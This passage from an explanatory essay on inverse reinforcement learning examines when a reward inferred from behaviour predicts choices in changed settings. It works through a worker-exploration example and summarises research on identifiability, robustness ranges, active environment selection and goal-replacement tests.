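| Every goal halves | 3 (0.95) | 1.5 (0.82) |
| A free day with no goal | 3 (0.95) | 0 (0.50) |
| A new job with a goal worth −2 | 1 (0.73) | −2 (0.12) |

The further bonus causes no disagreement because both modellers add it to the same total. Suppose a modeller's estimate of the drive D is too high by c, so their estimate of every goal G_i is too low by c. Adding a known bonus B gives (D + c) + (G_i − c) + B, and c cancels. Replacing G_i with a known goal G_new gives (D + c) + G_new, which is too high by c.

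The error also cancels if the new goal comes from the same fitted model. To predict what Ann would do with Ben's goals, the modeller adds the estimated drive to Ben's estimated goal, which gives Ben's total. This assumes that the drive is equally strong in both of them. So the split matters when a modeller combines a drive estimated in one setting with a goal measured in another.

Suppose an assistant that follows instructions has inferred from Ann's record at work that she likes new suppliers, and she now asks it to plan a holiday. If it combines her instruction with the total reward it inferred from her work, it will look for novelty partly because of a bonus that doesn't apply on holiday. If it combines the instruction with only its estimate of her drive for novelty, the plan will depend on how it separated that drive from her goals at work.

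Economists have found a similar pattern in models where people plan ahead. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which predictions about changed circumstances are the same for every reward that fits the data. Behaviour can be predicted after a change that adds a known amount to payoffs or removes an option. Predicting behaviour after a percentage change in payoffs generally requires further conditions, which researchers have to check in the data. When one group is given another group's payoffs, its behaviour is unidentified except in special cases.

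Kalouptsidi and colleagues' study of American farmland shows that a model can fit the data well and still give misleading predictions. Farmers decide each year whether to plant crops, and changing the use of a field is costly. An earlier model set some of these costs to zero because little evidence was available. The study instead used farmland resale prices as outside evidence of the value of holding a field, and rejected the assumption that those costs were zero. Both models predict the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But when replanting becomes more expensive, as it might under a fertiliser tax, they can predict opposite responses.

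### When an unidentified reward is good enough

Many predictions do not require fully identifying the reward, even when circumstances change. Suppose an observer finds a reward that explains a person's behaviour in two environments and uses it to predict behaviour in a third. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward the observer could have found gives the correct prediction if and only if also watching the person in the third environment would not have ruled out any of those rewards.

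We can check this by extending the matrix from the earlier rank condition. With n states, the third environment adds n unknown values to the equations. If adding this environment raises the rank by exactly n, the new equations only determine those values and add no information about the reward. If the rank rises by more, some reward that fits the first two environments predicts the wrong behaviour in the third.

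The same reasoning works with a single observed environment. In the two-state workplace, one reward explained exploration by a premium of 3, and another by the value of the single step the worker then spent *informed*. Suppose a new arrangement makes the worker *informed* only 55% of the time, but each step spent there has a 50% chance of leading to another. With a discount factor of 0.9, each attempt then brings an expected discounted time in *informed* of

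0.55 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 1

which is the same as before. Both rewards therefore still predict a preference of 3, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which is right. They disagree only about arrangements that change how much informed time an attempt brings.

Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on a grid of squares where wind pushes the agent around. The agent's actions don't affect the wind, so its reward cannot be identified from any number of environments. But after four environments with different wind patterns, further ones added no information, and the learned reward produced the right behaviour under new wind patterns. In their simulated firm, a reward learned under two levels of variation in productivity also predicted investment correctly when the shocks were 15 times as large as those at the higher level.

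This is a strong argument that not every use requires identifying the reward. But the theorem assumes that the person has the same total reward in all three environments, and the free day removes part of it. An observer could satisfy the theorem's condition, or even identify the total reward exactly, and still not know what the workers will do without their bonus.

### How wrong the prediction can be

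Identification conditions also assume that the observer knows the person's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a tiny error in the policy can matter a great deal. In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it is in one of two states. Its actions have no effect on where it goes in the first environment and only a slight effect in the second, but that slight effect is enough to satisfy the rank condition.

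Suppose the observer infers the opposite reward, which penalises the state the agent likes. This reward explains the agent's behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. In a third environment, where an action can determine the next state, a policy based on the inferred reward loses about 4.81 in value, when the most reward an agent could collect is 10.

The workplace example has the same weakness. Suppose the rearranged job makes the worker *informed* after 99% of attempts instead of all of them. In principle, comparing the two arrangements identifies the reward. But the preference stays at 3 if the worker explores for its own sake, and falls only to 2.98 if they explore to become informed. (The drop is less than 1% because a worker who looks ahead also expects less from later attempts, which lowers the value of being in *fresh* and makes being *informed*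 slightly more attractive by comparison.) Distinguishing the two motives with reasonable confidence would take more than 300,000 choices.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two environments are. Each environment leaves certain changes to the reward undetectable, and the measure uses principal angles to compare these sets of changes. A second environment adds little if the two sets nearly coincide, but if they are far enough apart, a reward that explains behavior in both environments well enough will work in any other. They also prove that a reward learned in a single environment still works after sufficiently small changes to that environment.

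When no better data are available, an observer can at least calculate how uncertain a prediction is. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose finding the smallest and largest predictions across all rewards consistent with the data. The midpoint is the safest estimate, and its error is at most half the distance between the two.

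In one example, a simulated person called Alice likes a ball, a square and a triangle to different degrees. Her true preference for one route past these objects over another is 0.39, but the available demonstrations and comparisons allow any value from −0.62 to 1.02. Because this range includes both positive and negative values, the data do not show which route she prefers. Predicting the midpoint, 0.2, gives an error of at most 0.82, while picking an arbitrary reward that fits the data could give an error of about 1.64.

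Suppose we know that neither the drive nor the average goal is negative, so the drive is between 0 and 3. For the free day, the safest estimate of the preference for the new café is 1.5, which can be wrong by at most 1.5. A modeller who assumed a drive of 3 could be wrong by 3. The uncertainty depends on what we are predicting as well as on the data. For next month's choices at work, the largest possible error is 0, because every split predicts the same total.

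This approach needs some limit on the possible rewards, because if the drive and the goals could take any values, the range for the free day would be infinite and have no midpoint. Lazzati and Metelli assume that every reward is between 0 and 1. Economists also calculate ranges of this kind. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that choice data determine only a narrow set of predictions exactly, and they study how much one can still learn about the others.

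### Choosing where to observe

An observer who can choose the environments may be able to narrow the range quickly. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) consider cases where the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to obtain. For instance, a robotics laboratory can change an object's weight between trials, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

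Villin and colleagues' algorithm first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that, after the first phase, the loss in the available environments falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, however many environments are available. In a new environment, parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals may cause further error, which more demonstrations cannot reduce.

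They tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes, each with three goals of different value. A version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as an even spread over the mazes did with 100. The full method matched it after about 60. In another simulation, the environments differed to varying degrees. After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss in 1,000 unseen environments was 0.14 for the full method, 0.20 for an even spread and 0.24 for a single environment. When all the environments were about equally different, choosing among them hardly helped.

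Surprisingly, the algorithm often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. With the goals out of reach, the agent's behaviour revealed the rest of its reward. In an open maze of this kind, the simulated agent wandered at random, which showed that all the ordinary squares were worth the same to it.

An employer could do something similar by observing workers after they have earned the maximum bonus for the month. Another supplier can no longer increase their pay, so any remaining preference for new suppliers must have a different source. Villin and colleagues' method suggests this way to check a claimed split, although it would not choose the observation for that purpose, because it is designed to find the total reward and has no separate term for a drive.

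### Replacing the goal as a test

A claimed split makes a prediction that the total reward alone does not, and an observer can test it as follows:

1. Fit the model to choices people make while pursuing their usual goals.
2. Choose a new situation in which the goal is absent or has a known value, and write down the prediction D + G_new.
3. Put some of the same people in that situation, chosen at random, and leave the others as they were.
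4. Compare their choices with the prediction and with those of the people whose goals did not change.

The free day is the simplest version. The modeller with a drive of 3 expects the workers to choose the new café 19 times in 20 (95%), and the modeller with a drive of 0 expects 10. Observing twenty choices would usually be enough to tell which drive is wrong.

Passing this version is weak evidence for a drive of 3, however, because that modeller predicts no change, and people who explored out of habit wouldn't change either. A better test gives the workers a goal that counts against exploring, such as a payment worth 2 for choosing the familiar option. Their preference for exploring would then be 3 if they explore only out of habit, 1 if they have a drive of 3, and −2 if they have a drive of 0.

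Testing several goals also helps show what went wrong. In the next table, an analyst claims a drive of 3 and tests that claim on two workforces.

| Value of the new goal | Predicted preference | First workforce | Second workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |

Every prediction for the first workforce is too high by 1. The additive model is fine but the split was wrong, and a drive of 2 fits all three results. No single correction works for the second workforce, whose preferences change only half as much as the analyst expected. These workers may care less about the new goals than the analyst assumed. Or the drive may change with the goal, as the desire for approval seemed to when onlookers knew that participants were being paid. If the drive does change, R_i = D + G_i is the wrong equation, and no choice of D would make it reliable.

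If a shared drive is equally strong in everyone, people given the same known goal should also have the same preference. With a drive of 3, a goal of −2 and 200 choices per person, estimates of each person's preference should center on 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. A much wider spread would be evidence against equal strength, even if the average were exactly 1. The spread could come from differences in the drive or from personal goals that the experiment did not remove.

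A preference that survives many different replacements could still come partly from a goal that stays constant, such as impressing colleagues. A preference that disappears with the bonus is easier to interpret, because either the drive must be absent or another motive must be cancelling it.

### Tests with robots and people

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on a simulated robot arm in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*. They assume that an agent's reward is a known task reward plus an unknown "common-sense" reward that is the same in every task. For example, a household robot whose task is to mop the floor should also save electricity and handle fragile objects carefully. In the experiments, the common-sense reward was for moving the arm at a certain speed or, in separate tests, for keeping the size of its actions near a target.

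The method first learned the speed reward from demonstrations of one task. The imitating agent moved at the right speed during learning, but a new agent trained with the learned reward on the same task did not reach that speed. The correlation between the learned and true rewards was only 0.18. The imitating agent's success was therefore no evidence that the method had found the true reward.

Glazer and colleagues first learned a reward from five versions of a task, with the target in different places, and it worked for new versions of that task. New agents reached 82% to 93% of the desired speed on those versions, but only 20% to 50% on other tasks. The researchers then learned the reward from six tasks with five versions each, and used it to train an agent on a task that was not among the six.

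| Agent on the new task | Average speed | Success at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true speed reward | 0.81 | 100% |
| Trained on the learned speed reward | 0.69 | 98.9% |
| Trained on the task reward alone | 0.32 | 100% |

The correlation with the true reward was now 0.88, which is good evidence that varied tasks can reveal a shared part when the observer knows the task rewards. Testing only new versions of a familiar task would have missed the earlier failure, so a goal-replacement test should use goals that differ substantially from the originals. However, the conditions were favourable because the researchers built the demonstrators to maximise exactly the sum that the method assumes.

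In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) ran a related test with people. They wanted a robot to anticipate how a person would assemble a model aeroplane without first watching that person do it. Each participant demonstrated a simpler assembly task, from which the researchers estimated how much that person minded movement, physical effort and mental effort. They used these estimates to predict the person's actions on the aeroplane, and report that the preferences transferred effectively.

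This supports the idea that people bring some preferences from one task to another. It does not test whether different people have the same preferences, because the predictions for each person used that person's own weights. Researchers could test that with the same design by also predicting each participant's actions from everyone else's average weights. If these predictions were nearly as good as those from the person's own weights, and clearly better than predictions that ignored effort, the participants would probably have similar attitudes to effort. If only the personal weights predicted well, the preferences would be stable across tasks but not shared.
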